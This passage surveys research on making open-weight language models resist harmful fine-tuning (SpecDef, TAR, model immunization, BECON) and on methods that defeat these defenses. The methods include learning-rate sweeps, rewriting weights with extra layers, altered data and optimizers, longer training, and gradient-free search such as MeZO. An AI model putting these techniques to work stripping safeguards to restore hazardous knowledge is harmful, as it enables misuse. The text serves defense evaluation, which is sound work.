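Rosati and colleagues' experiments with images suggest that this happens. They started with a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from which another method had erased Van Gogh's style. They applied SpecDef to all 48 of its cross-attention matrices, which connect the text prompt to the image, and then tried to retrain the style at five learning rates. They measured how much less the defended model's images resembled a set of Van Gogh-style reference images than an undefended model's images did after retraining.

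At a multiplier of 10,000, there was a clear gap at the three highest learning rates and essentially none at the two lowest. At 100,000, only the lowest rate closed the gap, and at a million, none did. Each tenfold increase in the multiplier therefore lowered the highest rate that worked by about a factor of ten, as the theory predicts. But the smaller learning rates did not slow learning, because at every rate that worked, the style came back within the same 50 passes through the training images.

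The single-weight example suggests why. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one step moves the inserted weight from 0.001 to 0.00101 and the product from 2 to 2.02, a reasonable update. The enlarged weight multiplies the effect of every step, so tiny steps are enough. Weights elsewhere in the network would barely move at this rate, so the attack succeeds only if the model can learn the task mainly through the enlarged directions. That may be easier when learning a painting style than when learning hazardous biology.

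A toy problem, in which a small network learned to separate two intertwined spirals of points, gives some evidence on the other side. The researchers searched learning rates down to 10⁻⁹. The best rate for Adam (the optimizer on which AdamW is based) dropped from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, but accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data still fell from 81% to 65%, so lowering the rate did not restore the attacker's accuracy. The question seems open for language models, and the published runs at ordinary learning rates probably overstate how much protection a multiplier of 10,000 gives.

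The stopping rule may also make the defense look stronger than it is. Each run ended as soon as perplexity doubled, so a model that would have recovered later still counted as destroyed. The ordinary networks that Cohen and colleagues trained kept learning at the edge of stability. The defended models had curvature thousands of times higher, so most of them probably would not have recovered, but the experiments don't show this.

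### Optimizers that account for curvature

An obvious response to steep curvature is an optimizer that measures it and takes smaller steps in the steep directions. Rosati and colleagues tried three optimizers in the same relearning experiment on hazardous biology. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and scale that weight's step accordingly. Muon treats the update to each matrix as a whole, keeping its directions but discarding its singular values so that no direction dominates.

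| Optimizer | Learning rates at which the undefended model passed 60% | Lowest tested multiplier at which every run diverged |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Sophia | 2 of 3 | 1,000 |
| AdaHessian | 3 of 3 | 10,000 |
| Muon | 1 of 3 | 100,000 |

Muon could train the defended model at larger multipliers than the other two optimizers could, and a multiplier of 1,000 sped up its training. But none of the three could train the model once the multiplier was large enough. Each was tested at only three learning rates, so the doubts about lower rates apply here too.

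The spirals problem helps explain the result because its network was small enough for the researchers to compute all of the curvature. Most of the steep curvature lay in interactions between weights in different layers, where changing one weight changes the slope for the other, as with a and c in the three-weight example. Sophia and AdaHessian track only how the slope for a weight changes when that weight itself changes, so they miss these interactions.

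Newton's method, which uses the full curvature, would not have this problem. Rosati and colleagues argue that SpecDef slows it in another way, because the curvature changes quickly as the weights move and a measurement soon goes out of date. Their evidence is thin. Newton's method had only about 62% accuracy on the spirals both before and after SpecDef, so it had little room to fall. The result for KFAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer, is more informative, because accuracy fell from 84% to 62%.

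### Raising the condition number for harmful data only

SpecDef blocks fine-tuning on every kind of data. Rosati and colleagues leave a selective version to future work. They point to model immunization, a defense by Zheng and colleagues that raises the condition number for the harmful task while keeping it low for others.

Zheng and colleagues analyze a simple attacker who keeps the released model's feature extractor fixed and trains only a linear layer on top. The extractor turns each input into a list of numbers. If the loss is squared error, its curvature depends only on the data and the extractor.

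Under their definition, an extractor is immunized if it meets three conditions:

- The condition number for the harmful task is much higher with the extractor than without it.
- The condition number for the original task is no higher with the extractor than without it.
- The model still performs about as well on the original task.

Whether such an extractor exists depends on how the harmful and harmless data differ. Suppose the inputs have two features. On harmful data, the curvature is 100 along the first feature and 1 along the second. On harmless data, it is 1 along the first and 100 along the second. Both tasks have a condition number of 100. If the extractor multiplies the first feature by 10, the curvature along it rises by a factor of 100. The harmful task then has curvatures of 10,000 and 1, so its condition number rises to 10,000, while the harmless task has curvatures of 100 and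 100, so its condition number falls to 1.

If the two datasets had the same curvatures along the same features, any change to the extractor would affect them equally and immunization would be impossible. This matters for language models because harmful and harmless texts share much of their content. For example, questions about dangerous pathogens use much of the same vocabulary and reasoning as questions about medicine.

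To find an extractor in practice, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to ordinary training. One applies to the curvatures of the harmless task:

½ × (largest squared − average of squares)

It is zero when all the curvatures are equal, so minimizing it evens them out. The other applies to the curvatures of the harmful task:

1 / [½ × (average of squares − smallest squared)]

This penalty is small only when the average is far above the smallest value, so minimizing it spreads the curvatures apart. They prove that a small enough gradient step on either penalty moves the condition number in the intended direction, provided no two curvatures tie for the extreme value.

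They report that the method also works on two kinds of deep image classifier, although the theory covers only linear models. The theory assumes a weak attacker who trains only the last layer, but someone with the weights can retrain or replace the extractor too. Even the weaker attacker could solve a small problem of this type directly with linear algebra, without any descent steps. A high condition number would then matter only if it were extreme enough to cause rounding errors.

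Nguyen and colleagues extend the approach to language models. They derive a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains after a given number of steps, which is better evidence that fine-tuning is slow than an upper bound would be. The bound is large when the condition number is high and the gradients during fine-tuning are small, so their method, BECON, trains for both.

High condition numbers and small gradients are connected. On a bowl-shaped loss, the squared length of the gradient is at least twice the smallest curvature times how far the loss is above its minimum. If the smallest curvature is 1 and the loss is 1 above the minimum, the gradient's length must be at least 1.4. If the smallest curvature is 0.0001, the length can be as low as 0.014. A defender who wants a flat region far from the harmful optimum therefore has to make some curvatures very small.

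Exact curvature takes far too much computation to find for a language model, so BECON estimates it from gradients. It splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and computes a gradient for each. The longest gradient gives a rough lower bound on the largest curvature, and the shortest gives a rough upper bound on the smallest. Training then pushes these two bounds apart. Nguyen and colleagues report that the model better resists harmful fine-tuning and relearning while keeping most of its usefulness and trainability.

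### What a knowledgeable attacker can do

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef would not stop an attacker who knew about it. The inserted layer exactly cancels the enlargement, so multiplying it with the enlarged matrix gives back the original. A defender might be able to disguise the inserted layers, but they prove a more general limit that would apply even then.

The limit concerns M, the largest singular value in the defended network. For any whole number k, there is an equivalent network with at most k times as many layers and no singular value above the k-th root of M. If M is a million, a network with twice as many layers can bring it down to 1,000, and one with six times as many can bring it down to 10. An attacker who can build the larger network can fine-tune it at an ordinary speed. The computation required grows linearly with k.

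The size of the network the attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the multiplier M. The defender can raise M from a million to a trillion with no extra effort, but this only doubles the required size, so no multiplier the defender could realistically use would make the attack impractical.

The paper tests this on SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all of its layers. The attack needed a model about 4 times as large as the defended one for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for 10 million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are inconvenient, but an ordinary gaming graphics card has enough memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same growth would produce a model with more than 100 billion parameters, which would stop most hobbyists but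 not a well-funded company.

The attacker has to add extra layers only where the defender has changed the weights. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with a single defended matrix, three extra layers were enough to undo a multiplier of a billion. To impose the full burden on the attacker, a defender has to apply SpecDef throughout the model, which doubles the model's size for everyone.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about activation functions and inputs, a defender can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. They conclude that any defense that works by slowing convergence is open to the same attack. This seems too strong, because their own analysis of earlier defenses found singular values close to those of the undefended model, never above about 15, which left no large values for the attack to shrink. In an appendix they accept that their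 framework does not rule out such defenses as a class. The theorem is best read as a limit on defenses that rely on very large singular values.

The paper distinguishes two settings in which a developer might want a defense. In the safety regime there is no adversary, and the defense is meant to stop people from removing safeguards by accident, for example when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents. In the security regime, motivated attackers who may have considerable skill and money try to remove the safeguards. The paper recommends convergence-rate control only for the safety regime. For the security regime, it suggests hardware that verifies what is running on it, encryption that allows only certain computations, or making the attack more expensive by adding other defenses, including gradient obfuscation.

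Even in the safety regime, SpecDef in its current form has limited use. A company that fine-tunes a protected model on its own documents would not remove the safeguards by accident, but it would not get a fine-tuned model either. SpecDef suits developers who want people to run a model but never adapt it, and most people who release open weights want others to adapt their models.

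## The case that attackers have not needed gradient-free search

An attacker whose fine-tuning run fails can keep using gradients and change the data, learning rate, number of steps or optimizer, or rewrite the weights into an equivalent form. Most published defenses have failed against one of these changes, which suggests that attackers have had little reason to abandon backpropagation. The attackers in this literature are researchers testing defenses, and none of the evidence below comes from real misuse.

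### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) uses meta-learning, which means training a model for how it will behave after further training. Tamirisa and colleagues use it to find weights from which the model learns a harmful task poorly, whereas the usual goal is to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

The defense against hazardous knowledge starts with a simpler safeguard, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward random vectors while training continues on ordinary text. Used alone, this safeguard does not survive fine-tuning. A model with only this protection scored 27% on hazardous biology questions before an attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 62% on average afterwards.

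The defender then repeats a loop 750 times:

1. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points in that run, the defender measures how far the copy is from what the defender wants, using harmful data that the simulated attacker did not train on, and computes the gradient.
3. The defender applies this gradient to the original weights, together with a second gradient that preserves ordinary abilities.

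The gradient in step 2 is an approximation. Changing the original weights also changes the path of the simulated attack, so an exact calculation would have to backpropagate through all 64 steps. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose the harmful loss is (w − 3)², the model starts at w = 0, and the attacker takes one step with a learning rate of 0.1, which moves w to 0.6. TAR would use the slope at that point, −4.8. The exact derivative of the post-attack loss with respect to the starting weight is −3.84. Both are negative, so the defender would move w further from 3 in either case. Moving w doesn't help much in this toy problem, because an attacker who takes more steps still reaches 3.

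How well the defense works depends heavily on which quantity the defender optimizes. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's loss, it exploded in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low later, so the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success training the attacked copy to have high entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words. This eventually stopped the simulated attacker along its whole run.

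### What the first tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 26 fine-tuning runs for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. They varied the data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size. Some runs used LoRA instead of training all the weights. Most runs lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The table gives average accuracy on hazardous questions, with the strongest earlier method for comparison.

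| Subject | Undefended model | Best earlier method, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method, but the defended models also scored about 11 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 64% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 73% on a model with ordinary refusal training.

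One experiment suggested that the protection depended on which attacks the defender had simulated. An early version of TAR had not trained against attackers who fine-tune on a sequence of harmless and harmful data, and two such attacks raised biology accuracy to 59%. When the defender added a short version of the attack to the training loop, accuracy fell to 30%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that defenders can patch weaknesses. That seems right, but defenders can only patch attacks they have thought of, and attackers choose theirs afterward. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR's resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range used in training.

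### What later tests of TAR found

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), they found that changing the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data overturned conclusions from the original evaluations.

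Tamirisa and colleagues traced the seed result to a data-loading tool that replaced their chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks used only data orders already used to train the defense. After they corrected this, the harmful loss still stayed high for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but between 500 and 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the data. They also found that hazardous text in the supposedly harmless dataset had left the first TAR models open to attack through prompts alone.

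In a learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues, TAR resisted relearning at a rate of 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁵ relearning took only about 66 steps. TAR's simulated attacks on hazardous knowledge had used rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the lowest rate in the original tests was 2 × 10⁻⁶. The successful rate of 10⁻⁵ lies between that lowest tested rate and the simulated rates. However, Rosati and colleagues ran their own version of the attack, so the learning rate may not be the only difference.

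*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of search. The study ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of the training settings for each pairing, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general benchmark by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five models with added defenses, one of them defended with TAR. *TamperBench* measures refusals, which TAR protected poorly in the TAR paper's own tests, so the result is weaker evidence about TAR's protection of hazardous knowledge.

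Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers test the same kinds of defenses, the best resist only several hundred steps.

### Changing the data, the settings or the starting weights

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind gradient sealing, tested whether defenses fail whenever the real attacker differs from the one the defender expected. They changed one part of the attack at a time against each of four defenses. IMMA and MIMA protect image generators from learning an artist's style, and the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues protects image classifiers. CLAMP, which aims to keep long fine-tuning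 runs from making progress, covers both kinds of image model, and Li and colleagues also tested it on language models.

The protection score compares the defended model with the undefended one after the same attack. If the undefended model reaches 0.8 on the harmful task and the defended model reaches 0.6, the protection score is 25%. A protection score of zero means the defense made no difference, and a negative one means the defended model learned the harmful task better than the undefended model did.

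The simplest change to the data was to rewrite the captions. The defender had trained against captions that named the artist. When the attacker described the style without the name, IMMA's protection for Van Gogh's style fell from 17.6% to 6.5%. The weights suggest that the defense depended largely on the name. Immunization had amplified the model's response to the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, its response to other artists' names only 11 to 15 times, and its response to random directions hardly at all. Training IMMA on five captions didn't fix this, probably because all five still contained the name.

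Raising the learning rate tenfold also weakened the defenses. For Thomas Kinkade's style, IMMA's protection dropped from 18.4% to 0.8%. The undefended models learned about as well as before, so the drop came from the defended model learning better. MIMA's average protection fell from 20.8% to −5.3%. Training IMMA and CLAMP against the attacker's higher learning rate did not restore protection to its original level for any of the five artists.

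SpecDef fails in the opposite direction. A high learning rate makes training diverge, but a low one may get past the defense. An attacker doesn't need to know which kind of defense they are facing, because sweeping the learning rate in both directions covers either case.

Li and colleagues also switched the optimizer to Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. The theory behind the condition-number method concerns plain gradient descent. The switch cut the method's protection from 35.6% to 10.1% on a set of vehicle photographs and from 5.6% to 0.9% on flowers. The earlier attack had already used the best learning rate for each dataset.

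The attackers' last change rescaled the model's weights without changing its outputs. For example, a model that multiplies the weights 2 and 3 gives the same result if they become 20 and 0.3. But adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the product from 6 to 6.2 in the original model and from 6 to 8 in the rescaled one, so the same update has ten times the effect. Rescaling an image generator's attention layers this way before fine-tuning cut CLAMP's protection for Kinkade's style from 30.5% to 7.0%. SpecDef also rescales weights without changing the outputs, but it does so to defend the model by making training unstable.

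Most of this evidence comes from image models, and the protection was often modest. For language models, Li and colleagues tested only CLAMP, on three models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the defended models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. When the attacker added an optimized string of text to the training requests, the rate rose to between 60% and 82%. The string also made harmful fine-tuning more effective on undefended models, so some of the increase is unrelated to the defense.

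### Training for longer

An attacker may only need to train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues argue that this problem is structural, because the defender chooses the defense before release and the attacker then decides how long to train. They surveyed fifteen defenses and found that each relies on limited assumptions about the attack, such as that it changes the weights only slightly or resembles a short simulated attack. Enough training should take the model beyond what the defender prepared for.

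They tested six of the fifteen defenses on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack was ordinary LoRA fine-tuning for three epochs on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, repeated at three learning rates. All 72 defended runs produced a more harmful model than the one the defender had released, with an average increase of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

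The count of 72 makes the result look more uniform than it was, because the smallest increase was 0.022. In some runs the attacker also damaged the model. Under a defense called VAA, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B rose to 0.363 before falling back to 0.241, while accuracy on general questions dropped from 46% to 26%, so an attacker would probably not want that model.

The one clear exception is VAA on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended Zephyr started with 43% accuracy on general questions, against 66% for the undefended version, so the defense may have worked partly by making the model less capable. Zloczower and colleagues also note that the attack was limited to three passes through the data, and a longer one might have succeeded. They ran each setting once and did not test TAR or SEAM.

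These results would be hard for gradient-free search to match. The whole attack used each of 9,000 examples three times, or 27,000 forward and backward passes. The SPSA attacks on classifiers could use about a million forward passes to change a single picture.

### Whether anyone has tried gradient-free weight search

The tests described so far all changed the weights through fine-tuning. The table lists what each evaluation tried and which of its methods came closest to a search that uses only scores.

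| Evaluation | Attacks | Search that used only scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, on TAR | Up to 26 fine-tuning runs with four types of optimizer | None |
| Rosati and colleagues, on SpecDef | Fine-tuning with several optimizers, quantization, added layers | None |
| Li and colleagues, on four defenses | Fine-tuning with altered data, settings or starting weights | Random strings for the training text |
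| Zloczower and colleagues, on six defenses | Fine-tuning for three passes through the data | None |
| Hossain and colleagues, on 21 models | Eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on internal activations | Trials of training settings |

None of the five includes a finite-difference or evolutionary attack on the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap by listing their focus on supervised fine-tuning as a limitation and calling for more varied attacks.

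Two of the evaluations do search by score, but over far fewer values than a model has weights. Hossain and colleagues use an automated tool that proposes fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate, and judges them by the results, though each trial is still a full fine-tuning run with gradients. This may be the most practical use of gradient-free search for an attacker, because there are only a handful of settings to search, compared with billions of weights.

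Li and colleagues come closest to directly comparing search with and without gradients. They used the model's gradients to propose candidate strings. As a control, they drew 128,000 random strings, as many as the gradient-guided search had considered, and kept the one with the best score. Fine-tuning with the gradient-guided string produced harmful answers 45 to 67 percentage points more often than fine-tuning with the random one, so gradients clearly helped, even on a defended model. But the search was over text rather than weights, and picking the best of many random draws is about the weakest kind of gradient-free search, since it never builds on a good result.

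Other attacks use neither gradient-based optimization nor weight search. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that such methods raised attack success against safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Researchers may have left gradient-free weight search out of their experiments because ordinary attacks had already succeeded, which would support the view that nobody needs it. They may also have assumed that it could not work on a model of this size, especially before the work by Qiu and colleagues on evolution strategies. Neither explanation is evidence about how the search would perform.

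### Why the search could still be useful

The failures of past defenses are good evidence that attackers did not need gradient-free search against them, but weaker evidence that attackers will not need it against future ones. Gradient-free search would matter against a defense that withstands changes to the data, learning rate, optimizer and training length, and few published defenses have been tested against all of these. Even SpecDef, which withstood several optimizers, failed against ordinary fine-tuning after the attacker rewrote the network with extra layers.

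The best reply to the case against gradient-free search is that it can be worth running for an evaluator even if it is never the most efficient attack. An attacker wants a harmful model with as little effort as possible, while an evaluator wants to know why fine-tuning failed. Comparing gradient-free attacks with gradient attacks is already a standard check for gradient masking in image classifiers, and an evaluator only has to run the search once. The evaluator could also apply the defense to a much smaller model, where the search needs less computation, although the defense may behave differently at that size.

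VAA on Zephyr would be a natural candidate for gradient-free search. Fine-tuning stalled at all three learning rates, and the published results don't show whether the gradient was hidden, the harmful loss was hard to lower by any method, or the model was too damaged to give useful answers. A successful gradient-free search would favor the first explanation.

The test would also be informative about defenses that have already failed. TAR's harmful loss stays high for about 500 steps and then falls in some runs. The released weights may sit in a flat region with lower loss nearby, in which case probes with a large enough perturbation radius might detect the slope long before step 500. If they could not, that would suggest the region is wide and TAR's simulated attacks changed the loss itself over some distance. An attacker can keep training either way, but a designer deciding whether to build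 on TAR would want to know which explanation is right.

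## Can finite differences train a model with billions of weights?

Gradient-free search can test a defended language model only if it can train an undefended one. The models discussed below have between 350 million and 66 billion weights, far more than the number of pixels in any of the classifier attacks. The main obstacle is noise, which can grow in proportion to the number of weights.

### The two-point estimator

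The usual estimator for language models is the two-sided SPSA probe from the classifier attacks, with two changes. The probe moves the weights θ instead of the pixels, and each entry of the random direction z comes from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) instead of being +1 or −1. The estimated slope along z is

s = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε)

where L is the loss and ε is the perturbation radius. The estimate of the gradient is s times z.

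Let g be the true gradient. For small ε, s is close to g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …, with one term for each weight. The estimate for weight i is this sum times zᵢ. The terms that involve other weights average to zero because the entries of z are independent and have mean zero. The remaining term, gᵢzᵢ², averages to gᵢ, so the estimate is correct on average.

A single estimate is very noisy, however. The square of its i-th entry averages |g|² + 2gᵢ², where |g| is the length of the whole gradient. (The extra 2gᵢ² appears because the fourth power of a standard normal number averages 3.) Even a weight with a slope of zero therefore gets a random push about as large as the entire gradient. Adding up the squares over all d weights gives

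average squared length of the estimate = (d + 2) × |g|²

With a billion weights, the estimate is typically about 32,000 times as long as the gradient.

To reduce this noise, the attacks on classifiers averaged over hundreds or thousands of directions per step, and each direction took two forward passes. For language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found in brief experiments that one direction per step worked best for a fixed number of passes.

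The perturbation radius ε adds another source of error. If the loss is measured only at θ and θ + εz, curvature distorts the estimated slope by an amount that grows with ε. A two-sided probe measures the loss at θ + εz and θ − εz instead. Curvature changes both losses equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. On a quadratic loss, the two-sided slope is exact at any radius. On other losses, the average estimate is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the original loss averaged over random perturbations. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that minimizing the smoothed loss is equivalent to single-step reinforcement learning with the negative loss as the reward.

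A very small radius also causes problems when each loss measurement is noisy. Ma and Huang (2025) point out in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* that shrinking the radius amplifies the noise. The two losses become nearly equal, and dividing their difference by a tiny ε magnifies any error in it.

### How much one step helps

A noisy estimate forces the weight holder to take smaller steps. On a quadratic loss, a step of −η times the estimate changes the loss in two ways. It lowers the loss by η|g|² on average, as a gradient step would. It also raises the loss by ½η² times the sum of the estimate's squared entries, each weighted by the curvature in its direction. Substituting the average |g|² + 2gᵢ² for each squared entry gives

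expected drop in loss = η|g|² − ½η²(|g|² tr H + 2gᵀHg)

Here H is the Hessian, and its trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The term gᵀHg equals |g|² times h, the curvature along the gradient.

The best step size is 1/(tr H + 2h), and the expected drop is then |g|² / [2(tr H + 2h)]. Gradient descent with its own best step size lowers the loss by |g|² / (2h). Dividing one by the other gives the slowdown for that step:

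slowdown = 2 + tr H / h

If every direction has the same curvature a, then tr H is d × a and h is a, so the slowdown is d + 2. Training a model with a billion weights would take about a billion times as many steps.

Now suppose that only 1,000 directions have curvature 1, the rest are flat, and the gradient lies within the 1,000. The slowdown falls to 1,002, even though the model still has a billion weights. Most of the random movement goes into flat directions, where it does not affect the loss. But if each of those flat directions had a curvature of just one millionth, together they would add about 1,000 to the trace and roughly double the slowdown.

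In practice, gradient descent can't always take its best step, because a step size that suits a flat direction may diverge in a steep one. A more realistic baseline is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ, where λ is the largest curvature. If the effective rank r = tr H / λ is at least 4, the slowdown relative to this baseline is between r + 2 and 2r.

The trace also limits the stable step size. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* that the largest stable step for the two-point method lies between 2/(tr H + 2λ) and 2/tr H, whereas for gradient descent it is 2/λ. A step size is stable here if the average squared distance from the minimum stays bounded. With larger steps, the average path may still converge while individual runs scatter increasingly far from it.

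In the narrow valley with curvatures of 20 and 1, gradient descent is stable up to a step size of 0.1 and the two-point method up to about 0.033. If the valley had a million gently sloping directions instead of one, gradient descent's limit would still be 0.1, but the two-point method's would fall to about 0.000002.

Momentum raises the limit for gradient descent, but Song and colleagues prove that it lowers the limit for the two-point method. They also trained a small image classifier with finite differences and found that the trace of the Hessian settled slightly below 2/η. This matches what Cohen and colleagues found for gradient descent, with the trace in place of the largest curvature.

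### The objection from dimension

Theorists had reason to expect finite differences to fail on large language models long before anyone tried them. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied methods that use only pairs of loss values. They proved that after a given number of steps, the guaranteed error on a convex loss with d weights is about √d times that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Because this error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, matching gradient descent takes about d times as many steps. They also proved that no method of this kind can do much better on every convex problem.

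Nesterov and Spokoiny's 2017 analysis of random gradient-free search contains the same dependence on d. Ma and Huang report that, in this analysis, the variance of the two-point estimate grows in proportion to d. They state that bringing the gradient of a smooth loss below a length δ takes on the order of d/δ⁴ loss evaluations.

Malladi and colleagues' finite-difference runs on a 13-billion-weight model took 20,000 steps, far fewer than the results above imply if taken at face value. Their runs with backpropagation took 625 steps, and multiplying that by d, the number of weights, gives about 8 trillion. Needing that many steps would rule the method out.

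The theorems are correct, but they cover the hardest problems in a broad class, and fine-tuning a pretrained model may be much easier. The formula above depends on the trace divided by a typical curvature, and this ratio equals d only when the curvature is spread evenly.

### MeZO

Malladi and colleagues developed MeZO (memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer) to save memory, not to get around a defense. Backpropagation stores gradients and the activations from the forward pass, and Adam keeps a running history for every weight. In their tests, this took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. On a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, they could fine-tune a 2.7-billion-weight model with Adam or a 30-billion-weight model with MeZO.

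A simple version of the two-point method would double the memory needed, because z is as large as the model. MeZO stores the seed instead, a starting value from which a computer can generate the same random numbers each time. It generates z as it goes, adds εz to the weights and measures the loss. It then regenerates the same z to subtract 2εz and measure the loss again, a second time to restore the original weights, and a third time to make the update. Anyone with enough memory to run a model therefore has enough to fine-tune it.

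The same trick makes the fine-tuned model easy to store. It differs from the original only by a sum of random directions, each multiplied by one number, so someone who has the original weights can rebuild it from a seed and the 20,000 slopes. For a 66-billion-weight model, these take less than 0.1 megabytes.

The main experiment used OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight model, with 1,000 training examples for each of 11 tasks. MeZO beat backpropagation or came within 1% of it on 7 of the 11. MeZO scored 91.4% and backpropagation 92.0% on judging whether a movie review is positive. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, they scored 84.7% and 84.9%.

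The count of seven is somewhat generous. Malladi and colleagues ran three versions of MeZO, which trained all the weights, a LoRA add-on, or a short prefix of extra vectors placed before the input, and counted whichever did best on each task. The version that trained all the weights came within 1% of backpropagation on six tasks. On two of those, COPA and ReCoRD, backpropagation left the model worse than before any fine-tuning, so matching it there was not much of an achievement.

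MeZO needed 32 times as many steps as backpropagation on OPT-13B. On RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, it ran for 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for backpropagation. But on a 30-billion-weight model, each MeZO step took about an eighth of the time and used an eighth as many processors, so the whole run used about half as many processor-hours. Malladi and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the implementation.

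MeZO also worked on models with 30 and 66 billion weights, where it usually beat in-context learning (putting worked examples in the prompt). The paper has no backpropagation results at that size because of the cost, so it is unclear how close MeZO came to matching backpropagation.

Another experiment by Malladi and colleagues bears directly on hidden gradients, because it trained RoBERTa-large on accuracy itself instead of the usual loss. A small change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation can't use it. MeZO raised accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 50.2% to 82.7%, close to the 83.0% it reached with the loss. On TREC, which tests sorting questions by type, it reached only 68.6%, against 94.3% with the loss. Finite differences can therefore train hundreds of millions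 of weights on an objective without a usable gradient, but not always well.

### Why MeZO worked

Malladi and colleagues' explanation is that the Hessian of a pretrained model has a low effective rank. They prove that if the effective rank near the current weights is at most r, the slowdown per step is proportional to r, regardless of the number of weights. They also prove a stronger result for the whole run, which additionally requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. Gradient-flattening defenses try to break this condition.

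They did not measure the effective rank of a large language model, because doing so takes too much computation. They rely instead on studies of other neural networks, which found a few large curvatures and many near zero, and on earlier work that fine-tuned models successfully with fewer than 200 parameters.

The MeZO experiments provide indirect evidence against a slowdown proportional to the number of weights, d. For the 66-billion-weight model, LoRA trains only 19 million weights, so a slowdown proportional to d would mean that MeZO converges thousands of times faster with LoRA. Instead, the full, LoRA and prefix versions converged at similar rates. This doesn't establish what the effective rank is.

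The explanation also depends on pretraining. MeZO worked only when each task was written as a natural prompt, so that the model could answer by predicting the next word, much as it had in pretraining. The theory accordingly assumes that the model has already trained for many steps on something close to the new task. That assumption fits relearning much better than learning a capability the model never had.

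### Successors since 2023

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of steps or the noise. *FZOO* (2025) reports that MeZO-type methods need tens of times more steps than ordinary training. Its method uses one-sided differences over a batch of perturbed copies and adjusts the step size according to how widely their losses vary. On average it was 3% more accurate than MeZO with a third as many forward passes. On RoBERTa-large it needed 18 times fewer passes, which brought its speed close to Adam's.

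*AdaMeZO* (2026) introduces a method that imitates Adam without storing Adam's running history. On OPT-1.3B, the method beat MeZO on all but one task. MeZO compares less favorably with backpropagation in this paper than in the original experiments. On RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class, MeZO averaged 64.8% and backpropagation 73.0%. The gap was about one point on one sentiment task and almost 18 points on topic classification.

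Low-rank estimators perturb each weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the thin matrices in a rank-2 perturbation have 16,384 entries in total, whereas MeZO perturbs each of the matrix's roughly 17 million entries independently. Gradients in fine-tuning are close to low rank, so a random low-rank direction may overlap with the gradient more than a fully random one does.

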